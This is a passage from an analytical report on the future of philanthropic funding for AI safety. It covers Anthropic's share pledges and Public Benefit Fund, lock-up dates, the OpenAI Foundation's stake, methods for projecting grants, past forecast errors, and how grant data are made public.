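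Estimates of employees' giving also need to separate shares they have only promised from shares they have already transferred to a charity. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell how much of the $23 billion employees could still decide not to give.

### The Public Benefit Fund

In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a third source, a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund that would receive 5% of the company's shares. By the time Anthropic filed its prospectus eight days later, it had contributed 846.8 million shares, worth $70 billion at $83 each. The announcement made the contribution subject to shareholders' approval, but Token Runner found no mention of a vote in the prospectus.

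In practice, the fund's $70 billion is closer to a company budget than to the assets of an independent foundation. The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a 501(c)(3) charity. Anthropic chose this form so it could switch between different kinds of giving. Until it approves a governance structure, the board decides what the fund pays out, and the fund may donate, transfer or sell the shares. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political gifts, but has given no timetable for payments.

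The fund may pay for very little AI safety work. Anthropic said it keeps its own safety research inside the company because the research has commercial value as well as public benefit. Its examples for the fund were large donations to traditional non-profits, payments to specific groups of people, and help for workers affected by AI. A cautious planner would enter zero for AI safety until Anthropic names a purpose that includes it. The estimate matters because even 5% of the fund would be $3.5 billion.

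The board may add up to another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time the price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from $83. The first milestone is $124.50 and the next is $186.75. To reach a milestone, the share price must close above it on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days and have a ten-day average above it. Because the shares began trading on 19 November, Anthropic can't reach the first milestone before April 2027. At $124.50 a share, the fund's original shares would be worth $105 billion and the extra 2% could add about $45 billion.

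Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will be "dedicated to the public good" through the fund, the founders' pledges and the employee programme. The published figures add up to nearly 18%. The fund holds 5% of the diluted shares counted in June, the founders' pledges cover 8%, and the employees' pledges and the match would cover another 4.7% at TechCrunch's price. The difference may be due to rounding or to pledges that TechCrunch's estimate missed.

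### When the shares can be sold

Most people who owned Anthropic shares before the listing signed a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period. Lock-ups stop a rush of sales from driving down a newly listed company's share price. They also delay donations, because many of Anthropic's employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the main dates from the prospectus. The last two rows come from Canelakes.

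| Date | What becomes free to sell |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million shares held by staff, former staff, consultants and directors other than the founders |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million shares |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Shortly after the results for 2026 | 1.7 billion |
| By 17 May 2027, or earlier after first-quarter results | Most other holders' remaining shares, and some of the founders' |
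| By 18 November 2027, or earlier after third-quarter results | The founders' remaining shares |

Some employees could therefore sell on the first day, and selling all 315 million shares at $83 would have earned them $26 billion before tax. The batches between December and February include shares held by other kinds of owners, so readers can't tell from the table how much of each belongs to people who plan to give.

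For a founder in November 2026, the last factor in the formula was close to zero. If a quarter of the founders' shares become free to sell in May 2027, $2.9 billion of the middle estimate of $11.8 billion would be usable then. The quarter is an assumption, since Canelakes mentions only "a portion".

Even after the lock-ups end, the holders can't all sell at the latest price. The fund, the founders' pledge and the employee programme hold about 3 billion shares in total, 2.7 times as many as Anthropic and its investors sold in the public offering. In the MarketWatch article, Michael Kramer expects the shares coming out of lock-up to put downward pressure on the price if their owners sell. If the charitable sales averaged 10% below $83 a share, the three sources would raise about $224 billion instead of $249 billion. Spreading the sales over several years would reduce this loss but leave the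 money exposed to changes in the share price for longer.

### Shares already in donor-advised funds

A donor cannot take shares back from a donor-advised fund. According to Lichtenberg, Dario Amodei had put 4.6 million shares, worth $382 million at the listing price, into such funds by the end of September 2026. He no longer owns these shares, but he still votes them on behalf of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). They aren't in the 1.69 billion shares used for the founders' pledge, so they should go on a separate line.

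For these shares, the chance that charity gets the money is effectively 100%, but the portion meant for AI safety and the timing are still guesses. Allardice and Goldberg estimate that American donor-advised funds hold over $300 billion, of which only about a quarter leaves in a typical year. A fund that started with $1 billion, earned nothing and paid out a quarter of its balance each year would have paid out $250 million after one year and $763 million after five.

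Money leaves donor-advised funds more slowly than that suggests, because a substantial part of what one fund pays out goes into another. The average also hides accounts that pay out nothing for years. Adam Nash runs Daffy, one of the donor-advised fund providers that Anthropic works with. He expects AI employees to give faster than earlier donors did, but his company depends on such customers, so his forecast also deserves some caution.

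Tax rules encourage donors to delay grants, because they receive the full deduction when they contribute shares to the fund, even if it has not yet made any.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation holds about 26% of OpenAI. The company valued that stake at $130 billion in October 2025. The stake's value rose to about $220 billion by spring 2026, entirely because OpenAI's valuation had risen to roughly $850 billion.

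The $220 billion figure is now old. OpenAI had not yet listed in October, when Bradley Olson (2026) wrote in the Axios article *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the OpenAI and Anthropic listings would create the world's largest charitable organisations. Until there is a newer price, an estimate should give the date with the amount. Adding the $220 billion to Anthropic's November figures would combine values from two quite different moments in the market.

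In one respect the stake is more secure than the founders' pledge, because it already belongs to a non-profit and doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise. But the foundation doesn't have to turn the shares into grants quickly, and much of what it grants will go to causes other than AI safety. Its stated purposes include health and life sciences, as well as limiting AI's harm to jobs, the economy and mental health, especially children's. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba heads AI resilience, the programme that includes model safety.

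The estimate depends on the starting sum. If a tenth of the whole $220 billion stake eventually went to AI safety, the field would receive $22 billion. The same share of the $25 billion that the foundation has pledged to health and AI resilience would be $2.5 billion. The smaller figure is better supported because it starts from money the foundation has promised to spend.

US law requires private foundations to distribute at least 5% of their assets each year, but a charity can call itself a foundation without being in the tax category that the rule covers. For the OpenAI Foundation, 5% of its $220 billion stake would be $11 billion, which is 11 times the $1 billion it has pledged to grant in the first year. That pledge is less than 0.5% of the stake, but it is still far more than the $7.6 million that Beaty reports the foundation granted in 2024.

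### Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn

The formula is harder to apply to the established donors because outsiders know less about what they own. A prospectus lists directors, top executives, large holders and people selling in the offering, so it may omit an early investor with a small stake. A foundation's tax return shows the foundation's assets but not its founders' private wealth.

Moskovitz, who funds Good Ventures with Tuna, was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that the couple had moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. They didn't disclose which non-profit, so outsiders can't look up the stake's value. Like shares in a donor-advised fund, the stake is no longer part of their personal wealth, but it is unclear when it will be spent and on what.

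Past giving provides a rough check. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025. About $200 million of that came from other donors, leaving about $800 million from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. If the couple gave away between 5% and 10% of their capital that year, they had $8 billion to $16 billion. The percentages are assumptions, so this is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. The money also has to fund other causes. In July 2026, for instance, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion.

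Tallinn made some of the first investments in Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. His stake has presumably risen enormously in value, but his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund came to about $34 million in 2025 and about the same in the main round of 2026. For both established donors, past grants are a better basis for planning than a guess at their wealth.

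### If share prices halve

If a company's share price halves, so does the value of every pledge made in its shares. The table compares Anthropic's listing price with half that price, and OpenAI's spring valuation with half that valuation.

| Source | Full price | Half price |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion | $56 billion |
| The part of it for AI safety (middle guess) | $11.8 billion | $5.9 billion |
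| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $35 billion |
| Anthropic employees' pledges | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Anthropic's match | $46 billion | $23 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake (spring 2026) | $220 billion | $110 billion |
| Good Ventures (rough range, if all in shares that halve) | $8–16 billion | $4–8 billion |

Tallinn's total is too uncertain to include, but any Anthropic shares he holds would lose value in the same way. Good Ventures and Tallinn also hold other investments, so their losses would depend on more than one company.

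A pledge made in dollars stays the same size when the donor's shares fall. If the OpenAI Foundation's stake halved in value, its $25 billion pledge would rise from 11% of the stake to 23%. A donor with large outstanding pledges whose shares halved would lose more than half of the money it had not yet promised. For example, a foundation with $10 billion in shares and $2 billion promised to grantees has $8 billion available for new grants. If the shares halve to $5 billion, it still owes the $2 billion and has only $3 billion available, a drop of 63%.

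Stock options can lose more than half their value when the share price halves. An employee with an option to buy a share for $20 gains $63 when the price is $83, but only $21.50 when it is $41.50. An employee who had planned to give away the gain would have 66% less to give.

The other factors could fall at the same time. A founder whose fortune has just shrunk may give more slowly or keep more of it, and lower prices for one AI company could reduce the value of others. If Anthropic and OpenAI each had a 20% chance of losing half their value in a given year, and their values moved independently, there would be a 4% chance of both halving. If their values always moved together, the chance would be 20%. The real figure is probably somewhere in between, so planners should not count on a pledge of Anthropic shares to fully offset a fall in OpenAI's value.

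## Projecting future funding

Organizations can't spend donors' capital until it is granted, so planners also need to estimate how much money will arrive each year. Forecasters can extend a past trend, add up funders' stated plans, apply a typical payout rate to donors' capital, or weight several scenarios by their probability. Only the first two methods have a record long enough to check, and both have produced large errors.

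### Extending a past trend

The simplest projection adds the average annual increase to the latest year's total. In McAleese's data, grants for AI safety rose by about $13 million a year on average. Adding that each year to his 2024 total of $111 million gives $124 million for 2025 and $137 million for 2026.

The fairest test of the trend uses the four funders that appear in both McAleese's and Manifund's counts: Coefficient Giving, SFF, the LTFF and Manifund. They gave $187 million in 2024, from which the trend predicts $200 million for 2025 and $213 million for 2026. They actually gave about $393 million in 2025, about twice the prediction, and Manifund's expected figures for them in 2026 add up to $1.08 billion, about five times the prediction.

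A forecaster could use a percentage growth rate instead, but the projection then depends on which years they use to calculate it. The table applies three past growth rates to McAleese's total for 2024.

| Period used for the trend | Growth per year | Projection for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2024 | 7% | $127 million |
| 2017–2024 | 14% | $146 million |
| 2018–2022 | 129% | $584 million |

The last projection is the highest mainly because grants in 2018 were unusually low, at $4.3 million. At the start of 2025, nobody had a good reason to prefer the period that projection was based on.

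Projecting from past trends works best when a total depends on many separate decisions, so that unusual ones cancel out. In AI safety, one funder accounts for more than half of the expected total for 2026, and no one could have predicted from its earlier grants that it would decide to spend much faster. Small funders can also depart from past trends. The LTFF gave about $5–6 million a year through 2024, then $1.2 million in 2025.

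Extending the recent boom now would be the same mistake in the other direction. If the $566 million for 2025 doubled every year, the field would receive $18 billion in 2030. A trend is still useful as a baseline, because a more elaborate forecast should at least beat it.

### Adding up funders' plans

Funders know things about next year's funding that past grants don't show. Manifund lists how much it expects each funder to give in 2026, and on 1 November the entries totaled $1.85 billion.

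| Funder | Expected in 2026 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Its stated plan |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Manifund's guess |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | A target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | The most it plans to give to all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | A plan in a job posting |
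| SFF | $64 million | Recommendations from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AISTOF | $40 million | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20 million | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $11 million | Ten months of grants, scaled up |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | About $10 million | One year's share of a longer commitment |
| Manifund | $8 million | Ten months of donations, scaled up |
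| Transformative AI Fund | $4 million | Roughly what the LTFF had left when it closed |
| **Total** | **$1.85 billion** | |

Longview's entry has already changed a lot. In summer 2026 Manifund put it at $350 million, based on a running total on Longview's website. That total had risen from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and Manifund doubled the $177 million increase to cover a full year.

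That calculation assumes that Longview gives evenly through the year and that the website was up to date on both dates. The second assumption is doubtful because Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025 alone, so $89 million looks low for everything since 2018. Part of the jump may have come from grants being recorded late. The newer figure of $200 million is only a target. In a later job posting, Longview said it expected 2026 to be "substantially bigger" than 2025, when it directed over $75 million across all its causes.

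The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a quarter of the $1 billion it plans to grant over a year. That year started in March 2026, so some of the money may not go out until 2027. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, a programme that is only partly about AI safety.

Several smaller entries have similar problems:

- Macroscopic's $100 million is a ceiling, and its causes include animal welfare. It gave $30 million in 2025.
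- Astralis said in August that it had "mobilized" more than $60 million of its $100 million. The word could cover money raised but not yet granted.
- The German investor Jan Beckers launched the GTR fund on 14 September with €50 million to spend over three to seven years. Manifund's figure is about right for a full year, but the fund had less than four months of 2026 left.
- Manifund expects $40 million from AISTOF, while its own grant database puts AISTOF's 2026 giving at $25 million.
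- BlueDot's entry may be too low. It gave $1.18 million in 17 days of October, and at that pace it would finish the year at about $13 million.

Coefficient's entry matters more than all of these. By autumn, its public lists for the two relevant funds showed $287 million in grants for 2026. Another $240 million comes from three grants that Coefficient had announced but not listed: $160 million to Resolution, more than $70 million to Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Public records account for about $527 million, roughly half of the $1 billion. Outsiders can't tell how much of the rest Coefficient has already approved.

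The known overlaps are small by comparison. Part of the LTFF's remaining money is also listed under Lightcone Commons, AISTOF made $2.8 million of its grants through Manifund, and Coefficient may have supplied some or all of BlueDot's $11 million. These overlaps total less than $17 million, or 1% of the total. Any Coefficient money in Longview's total would increase the overlap.

A more cautious total is $1.46 billion, using Longview's and Macroscopic's giving for 2025, the $130 million in OpenAI Foundation grants, the $60 million that Astralis had mobilised, $25 million for AISTOF and $3 million for GTR. Limiting Coefficient's share to the $527 million in grants on public record would reduce the total to just under $1 billion, but this is almost certainly too low because Coefficient's database has gaps. These plans can reasonably be read as $1.5–1.9 billion in commitments, some of which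 will pay for work in later years.

These problems are hard to see from the total, which was also about $1.8 billion in the summer, when Longview's entry was $150 million higher. Manifund has since added Astralis and raised several other figures, which happened to offset the reduction.

This method is most useful for the year ahead. Few funders publish plans beyond that, and the richest new donors have not yet published any.

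### Applying a payout rate to capital

For later years, forecasters often start from the capital described in the previous section:

annual giving = charitable capital × fraction paid out each year

The best-known estimate of this kind is in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 19 May 2026). The estimate covers giving to all causes from three sources.

| Source | Calculation | Capital |
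|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of $850 billion | $220 billion |
| Anthropic's founders | 13% of $900 billion, of which they pledged 80% | $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | An older estimate of $20–40 billion, adjusted for a higher company value | $60 billion |
| **Total** | | **$370 billion** |

Ransohoff assumes donors will want to spend 10% a year, which gives $37 billion. For the upper figure, she assumes both companies double in value and donors spend 15%. This gives $111 billion, which she rounds to about $100 billion. She calls this "napkin math" and warns that the companies could run into trouble, the stock market listings could be delayed, or donors could spend more cautiously.

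The founders owned about 10% of Anthropic, not the 13% she assumed, so their pledge was worth $72 billion at her valuation. The share price then rose by more than enough to offset the smaller stake. At Anthropic's November listing price and OpenAI's spring valuation, the three sources are worth $398 billion, and a 10% payout would be $40 billion.

Her result has held up partly by luck, because the value of the capital can change very fast. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a Forbes estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder's wealth, which would make the seven pledges worth about $21 billion. At the listing ten months later, they were worth $112 billion. With a constant 10% payout, that increase alone would have raised the founders' projected giving from $2.1 billion to $11.2 billion a year.

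The payout rate is harder to defend. Ransohoff chose 10% because, by her figures, foundations pay out 5–9% a year and donor-advised funds 20–25%. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that 10% was "not a crazy assumption", since these donors may spend faster than earlier ones did. He also thought the possible outcomes varied much more than a single figure of $40 billion a year suggests.

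Reich pointed out that even wealthy people have tended to give only about 1–1.5% a year. At that rate, $370 billion would produce $3.7–5.6 billion a year. But Ransohoff's rate comes from institutions that already hold money for charity, while Reich's describes people who still own their wealth. The OpenAI Foundation belongs in the first group, and the founders' pledged shares mostly belong in the second until the founders give them away.

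Using a different payout rate for each source is more realistic. If the OpenAI Foundation paid out 5%, the founders 1.5% and the employees' charitable accounts 20%, Ransohoff's $370 billion would produce about $24 billion a year. If the foundation instead kept to the $1 billion it pledged for its first year, the total would be about $14 billion. Both totals overstate the employees' giving, because they treat all the employees' pledged shares as if already in donor-advised funds.

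Donors could plausibly move faster or slower. Reich notes that people who expect AI to end scarcity within 10 or 20 years have a strong reason to give before then. In Fortune (2026), Allardice and Goldberg describe newly rich people who feel overwhelmed by the choices and go back to work without giving.

Other writers sometimes leave out the lower part of the estimate's range. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), a series from the think tank Center for Global Development, introduces the subject with a figure of $50–100 billion a year, though one of its posts gives Ransohoff's $37–100 billion. The $13 billion difference between the lower ends is 23 times what Manifund counted for AI safety in 2025.

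### How much would go to AI safety

Forecasting AI safety funding from any of these figures requires multiplying it by the share that donors will give to the field. The table does this for Ransohoff's two figures and for the top of the range implied by Reich's rate.

| Share for AI safety | $5.6 billion a year | $37 billion a year | $100 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $56 million | $370 million | $1 billion |
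| 10% | $560 million | $3.7 billion | $10 billion |
| 30% | $1.7 billion | $11.1 billion | $30 billion |

A 1% share of even $37 billion a year in new philanthropy would bring AI safety less new money than the field received in 2025, while a 30% share of $100 billion would bring in 53 times the 2025 amount. Readers can therefore infer very little about AI safety budgets from a headline about tens of billions in new philanthropy.

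In mid-2026, someone who advises donors on AI safety published more detailed guesses about how much of each group's Anthropic stake will go to AI safety work that the adviser considers good.

| Owners | Share of Anthropic | Part of that stake for AI safety | Result, as a share of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 10% | 17% | 1.7% |
| Staff | 24% | 14% | 3.4% |
| Investors | 66% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
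| **Total** | | | **7.4%** |

The adviser rounded the total down to 7%, which would be $105 billion at the listing price. The staff figure in that total looks too high. It assumes that employees have pledged 65% of their stake, or nearly 16% of the company, but later reporting suggests that their pledges and Anthropic's match together cover about 4.7% of the company. If AI safety gets the same share of this smaller amount, the staff figure falls to 1% and the total to 5%, or $75 billion. Paying out 10% a year would then provide $7.5 billion annually. Not all of that would be new money, because some of the investors already fund the field.

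The adviser also said that large-scale giving by Anthropic's staff would probably begin three to nine months after a listing, which now means between February and August 2027. Anthropic's lock-ups make the later part of that period more likely. A projection that includes a full year of this money in 2027 is probably too early.

### Weighting scenarios by probability

A single projection doesn't show the chance that share prices collapse or donors change their minds. Scenario forecasts include these risks by describing several outcomes and giving each a probability. The expected funding is the sum of the amounts in each outcome, each multiplied by its probability.

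For example, in Manifold's prediction market *By the end of 2030, how much Anthropic money will have been* (2026), traders bet on how much money from Anthropic shares will reach charities of any kind. The market gives a probability for each range but no average, so the third column below lists an assumed amount for each range.

| Donated by the end of 2030 | Probability | Assumed amount | Probability × amount |
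|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | $0 | $0 |
| Under $100 million | 12% | $0.05 billion | $0.01 billion |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 14% | $0.5 billion | $0.07 billion |
| $1–3 billion | 16% | $2 billion | $0.32 billion |
| $3–10 billion | 23% | $6.5 billion | $1.50 billion |
| $10–30 billion | 16% | $20 billion | $3.20 billion |
| Over $30 billion | 13% | $50 billion | $6.50 billion |
| **Expected amount** | | | **$11.6 billion** |

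The expected amount is $11.6 billion, but the traders think there is almost an even chance that the total will be below $3 billion. More than half of the expected amount comes from the top range, which has a 13% probability. Assuming $100 billion instead of $50 billion for that range would raise the expected amount to $18.1 billion. A scenario forecast should therefore give the median as well as the expected amount.

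This market is weak evidence because it had only about a dozen traders and counts only donations its creator can verify. Money in a foundation or donor-advised fund doesn't count until it reaches a charity. One commenter guessed that the true total would be $5 billion but that the market would record only $500 million.

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, July 2026) presents a pessimistic, a middle and an optimistic scenario for AI safety funding from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. In the middle scenario, annual funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays about the same until 2035. PierreChuzeville says the post isn't a forecast. It gives no probabilities for the three scenarios, so readers can't calculate an expected amount.

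The jump comes from an assumption that both sources become easy to sell in 2028. That now looks late for Anthropic's founders, whose lock-ups end in 2027. The model also assumes that they will be very generous to AI safety, giving it $3.68 billion a year, or 4.7% of a $78.3 billion pool. If they gave 10% of the pool a year to all causes, nearly half of that money would have to go to AI safety. The donor adviser's guesses imply that about a fifth of the pledge would go to AI safety.

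PierreChuzeville also estimates that the field could responsibly use only $0.92 billion in 2028. Funders already expect to commit more than that in 2026. The two figures are defined differently, and many of the 2026 grants cover several years, but the limit still needs a better explanation before anyone relies on it.

A scenario model also shouldn't treat Anthropic's and OpenAI's values as independent, or the worst outcomes will look too unlikely.

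### How earlier projections turned out

In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere projected $189 million in AI safety funding for 2024. McAleese later counted $111 million, but $50 million of Sempere's total was for AI companies' own work and a British government taskforce, both of which McAleese left out. The table compares the items that appear in both.

| Funder | Projected for 2024 | McAleese's count |
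|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $80 million | $63.6 million |
| Future of Life Institute | $30 million | $5 million |
| Jaan Tallinn, mainly through SFF | $20 million | $13.2 million |
| US National Science Foundation | $5 million | $10 million |
| LTFF | $2 million | $4 million |
| **Total** | **$137 million** | **$95.8 million** |

Across these lines, the projection was 43% too high. Most of the error comes from the Future of Life Institute's cryptocurrency donation. Another reader replied at the time that the Institute would spend far less than $30 million in 2024. Two of the smaller lines differ partly because Sempere left out money from Open Philanthropy. His table also omitted two new programmes that together gave $12.9 million in 2024.

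Even this score depends on which spending is counted. Sempere's figure for Open Philanthropy was 26% above McAleese's count, but less than half of the $168 million that Coefficient later reported for its broader AI work that year. Sempere's table didn't define its scope, so both comparisons are defensible.

Funders have also misjudged their own giving. The LTFF planned to grant $8.4 million in 2024 but granted about $5.4 million. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced that it would give $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund found no sign that it had done so, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website.

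In 2026 the forecasts were too low instead. SFF expected to distribute $14–28 million in its main round and recommended $63.1 million. Tallinn's part alone exceeded that range at $34.1 million, so adding Moskovitz as a second funder doesn't fully explain the difference. One of the round's three tracks was estimated at $2–4 million and ended with $31.2 million. Lightcone Commons expected its first round to reach $15–25 million, but by November its forecast was about $45 million.

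The FTX Future Fund shows how completely a projection can fail. It gave $32 million in about six months of 2022, a pace that would have meant roughly $64 million in 2023. But by then FTX was bankrupt, and the fund gave nothing. No one could have predicted this from the fund's past grants or plans. A forecaster who assigned a 20% chance to FTX's collapse would have projected an average of $51 million, which was still far too high. But readers who saw the scenarios behind that average would have known that the amount could be zero.

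| Projection | Projected | Outcome | Outcome ÷ projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund's pace, extended to 2023 | $64 million | $0 | 0 |
| LTFF's plan for 2024 | $8.4 million | $5.4 million | 0.6 |
| Sempere's comparable lines for 2024 | $137 million | $95.8 million | 0.7 |
| McAleese's trend, four funders in 2025 | $200 million | $393 million | 2.0 |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | $15–25 million | About $45 million expected | 1.8–3.0 |
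| SFF, main round of 2026 | $14–28 million | $63.1 million | 2.3–4.5 |

These are only six cases, and two are projections that someone could have made but nobody published. Still, the projections for 2023 and 2024 were too high, and those for 2025 and 2026 were too low. If funders tend to fall short of their plans or exceed them in the same years, adding up more plans won't cancel out the errors.

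### What a projection should publish

A useful projection gives readers enough information to check it later. The table shows how a projection of the total that funders plan to give in 2026 could do this.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What it measures | Philanthropic grants committed to AI safety in 2026, using Manifund's definition |
| Date | 1 November 2026 |
| Range | $1.5–1.9 billion, with the forecaster's confidence that the result will fall inside it |
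| Main assumptions | Coefficient commits the full $1 billion, and the OpenAI Foundation grants $130–250 million |
| What would change it | A published list of the OpenAI Foundation's grants |
| When to score it | July 2027, and again a year later |

Projections shouldn't be scored too early, because some funders publish their grants late. The Future of Life Institute, for example, didn't publish its 2025 grants until July 2026. If a forecaster states ranges with 80% confidence, about four in five results should fall within them over many projections. If far fewer do, the next ranges should be wider.

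Forecasters should also keep their old figures public. Manifund's bulletin no longer shows the $350 million that Manifund once expected from Longview, and Longview has removed the page with its $200 million target. Unless someone saves the earlier versions, nobody will be able to check either number against Longview's 2026 total when it comes out.

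## How funding data are made public

The counts and projections in the earlier sections rely on records that were published either voluntarily or because disclosure was required. The routes to publication differ in what information they provide and how long it takes to appear.

| Route | What readers learn | Usual delay | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder's grant database | Recipient, amount and date | Weeks to months | The funder's staff |
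| US tax return | Payments, and grants approved but not yet paid | Up to nearly two years before filing | The foundation and its accountants |
| Written payout report | The grantmaker's reasons as well | Often many months | Grantmakers |
| Aggregator | Several funders' grants in one place | The funders' own delay, plus the wait for an update | One or two developers |
| Funder digest | Each funder's totals, plans and open calls | Weeks | A small organisation or volunteers |
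| Open platform | Applications, comments and decisions | Almost none | Applicants and grantmakers |

### Lists that funders publish themselves

Coefficient Giving keeps a separate database for each of its funds. According to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, these databases contain the vast majority of the organization's grants, and entries typically appear within a few months. Staff sometimes wait for the recipient to announce the grant first, and they combine some similar grants into one entry. An analyst who counts entries can therefore underestimate the number of grants and overestimate their average size, even if the total amount is right.

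Until mid-2025, most grants also had their own page with a short summary of the recipient's work. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* describes how the communications team drafted the text, the grant's investigator checked it, and the recipient sometimes suggested corrections. A backlog could then delay publication. Dropping the pages saved this work, but outsiders now have less information when they sort grants by cause.

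A short entry can be very useful if it has the right fields. The Hewlett Foundation, a large American funder, lists the amount, length, award date and type of support in its *Grants* database. One entry from April 2025 is for $1.5 million over 24 months, so an analyst can spread it evenly at $750,000 a year without contacting anyone.

Publishing a list of grants can be simple. Kavate (2024) reports in *Legacy Foundations Love Listing Out Their Grants. Billionaire Givers?* that Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey uses a Google Sheet and the Wyss Foundation posts a plain text list. But a funder that publishes voluntarily can also stop. Arnold Ventures, which manages the giving of Laura and John Arnold, took its grants database offline, and a spokesperson told Kavate that few people had used it.

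### What tax returns add

US private foundations must file an annual return, Form 990-PF, which anyone may inspect. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF*, line 3a lists all grants the foundation paid during the year, and line 3b lists grants it approved that year but had not yet paid by year-end.

Adding the two lists together counts some money twice. Suppose a foundation approves a $3 million grant in 2025 and pays $1 million in each of three years. Its 2025 return shows $1 million on line 3a and $2 million on line 3b. The next two returns each show $1 million on line 3a and nothing on line 3b, because foundations leave grants approved in an earlier year off line 3b. Adding both lines for all three years gives $5 million, while line 3a alone gives the $3 million the foundation paid.

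The return is due four and a half months after the end of the foundation's tax year, and the foundation can get an automatic six-month extension. A foundation that uses the calendar year could therefore make a grant in January 2025 and not report it until mid-November 2026. According to Kavate, the public usually waits a few years for the data. Anyone who wants a filed return sooner can write to the foundation, which normally has 30 days to send a copy unless the return is already freely available online.

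Tax returns are much less useful for grants from donor-advised funds. Coefficient Giving tells recipients that it typically recommends grants from its donor-advised funds at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so the payer is the community foundation rather than Coefficient. The community foundation is a public charity and files a different return, Form 990. The IRS tells such charities to name each US organisation that received more than $5,000 from them during the year. Each organisation gets one line, so a reader can't tell how much came from Coefficient's accounts and how much came from other donors' accounts.

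Some donors give almost entirely through donor-advised funds. Kavate found that these funds received 99% of recent grants from the foundation of Google co-founder Larry Page, and outsiders cannot tell where the money went next. Other donors give through several channels, only some of which file public returns. Bloomberg Philanthropies distributed $1.7 billion in 2022, but the return for Michael Bloomberg's foundation accounted for only $977 million, leaving out more than 40% of the giving.

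### Why EA Funds stopped relying on written reports

Tax returns and short database entries don't explain why a grantmaker chose a project. EA Funds, the LTFF's parent organisation, used to publish payout reports in which fund managers gave their reasons. Reports of this kind can also include second thoughts. In one, a grantmaker wrote that a $200,000 grant to the prediction-market company Manifold had arguably become much more costly in retrospect, because effective altruism had since lost a large part of its funding, but that they were still broadly glad to have Manifold around.

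In 2022 EA Funds launched a public database in place of these reports. Entries list the fund, the recipient, the amount and a summary of the project. EA Funds thought the reports were excellent, but writing them took time that fund managers could have spent on applications, and the reports came out later than it wanted. It expected to add database entries soon after each payment.

The LTFF approved 263 applications in the year to March 2023. If a written explanation takes two hours and a database entry takes ten minutes, writing explanations for all of them would take 526 hours and making database entries would take 44. Publishing only the entries would therefore save about 12 weeks of one person's work. The times are assumptions, but the LTFF had few staff, so even half that saving would have been worthwhile.

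The LTFF still published a written report on its grants up to April 2023, but by summer 2026 Manifund noted that the fund had not posted one for a long time. Without these reports, readers lose the managers' reasoning and can also lose information about failed applications, which some reports describe. The *Effective Altruism Grants project update*, an older report on a programme of small grants, gives 722 applications and 413 rejections at the first stage, figures that a list of successful grants does not include.

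### Combining the lists

Vipul Naik's Donations List Website was an early attempt to put many donors' records in one place. Naik and Issa Rice began developing it in January 2017. Rice's *Donations List Website tutorial and request for feedback* describes pages for each donor, each recipient and each donor-recipient pair. Other pages compare the money an adviser such as GiveWell claims to have influenced with the matching donations recorded on the site.

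The site is particularly useful for following money through intermediaries. To find out how much Open Philanthropy money reached MIRI indirectly, Rice looked for organisations that had received Open Philanthropy grants and also donated to MIRI, and then for employees of Open Philanthropy's grantees who had donated to MIRI themselves. These searches find possible routes, but a salary isn't a grant to whatever the employee later supports, so employees' donations don't belong in a correction for double counting. One reader used the site to find out where their own funding had originally come from.

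Rice acknowledged that the site's update schedule was somewhat arbitrary and that the same cause could appear under several names. In *Donation history*, Naik calls the site "preliminary, un-vetted". It is useful for finding individual donations, but totals calculated from it need checking.

Weinberg and Chen (2023) announced *OpenBook*, a site with about 4,000 grants and a simpler way to search them. Most of the data came from Naik and Rice, who had made their work free to reuse. Weinberg and Chen added a year of newer grants from Open Philanthropy, EA Funds and SFF. They also removed some donations by the Gates Foundation and by Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, because these dominated the data and had little to do with effective altruism. That was reasonable for a site about effective altruist giving, but totals from OpenBook therefore reflect their view of which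 donations to include.

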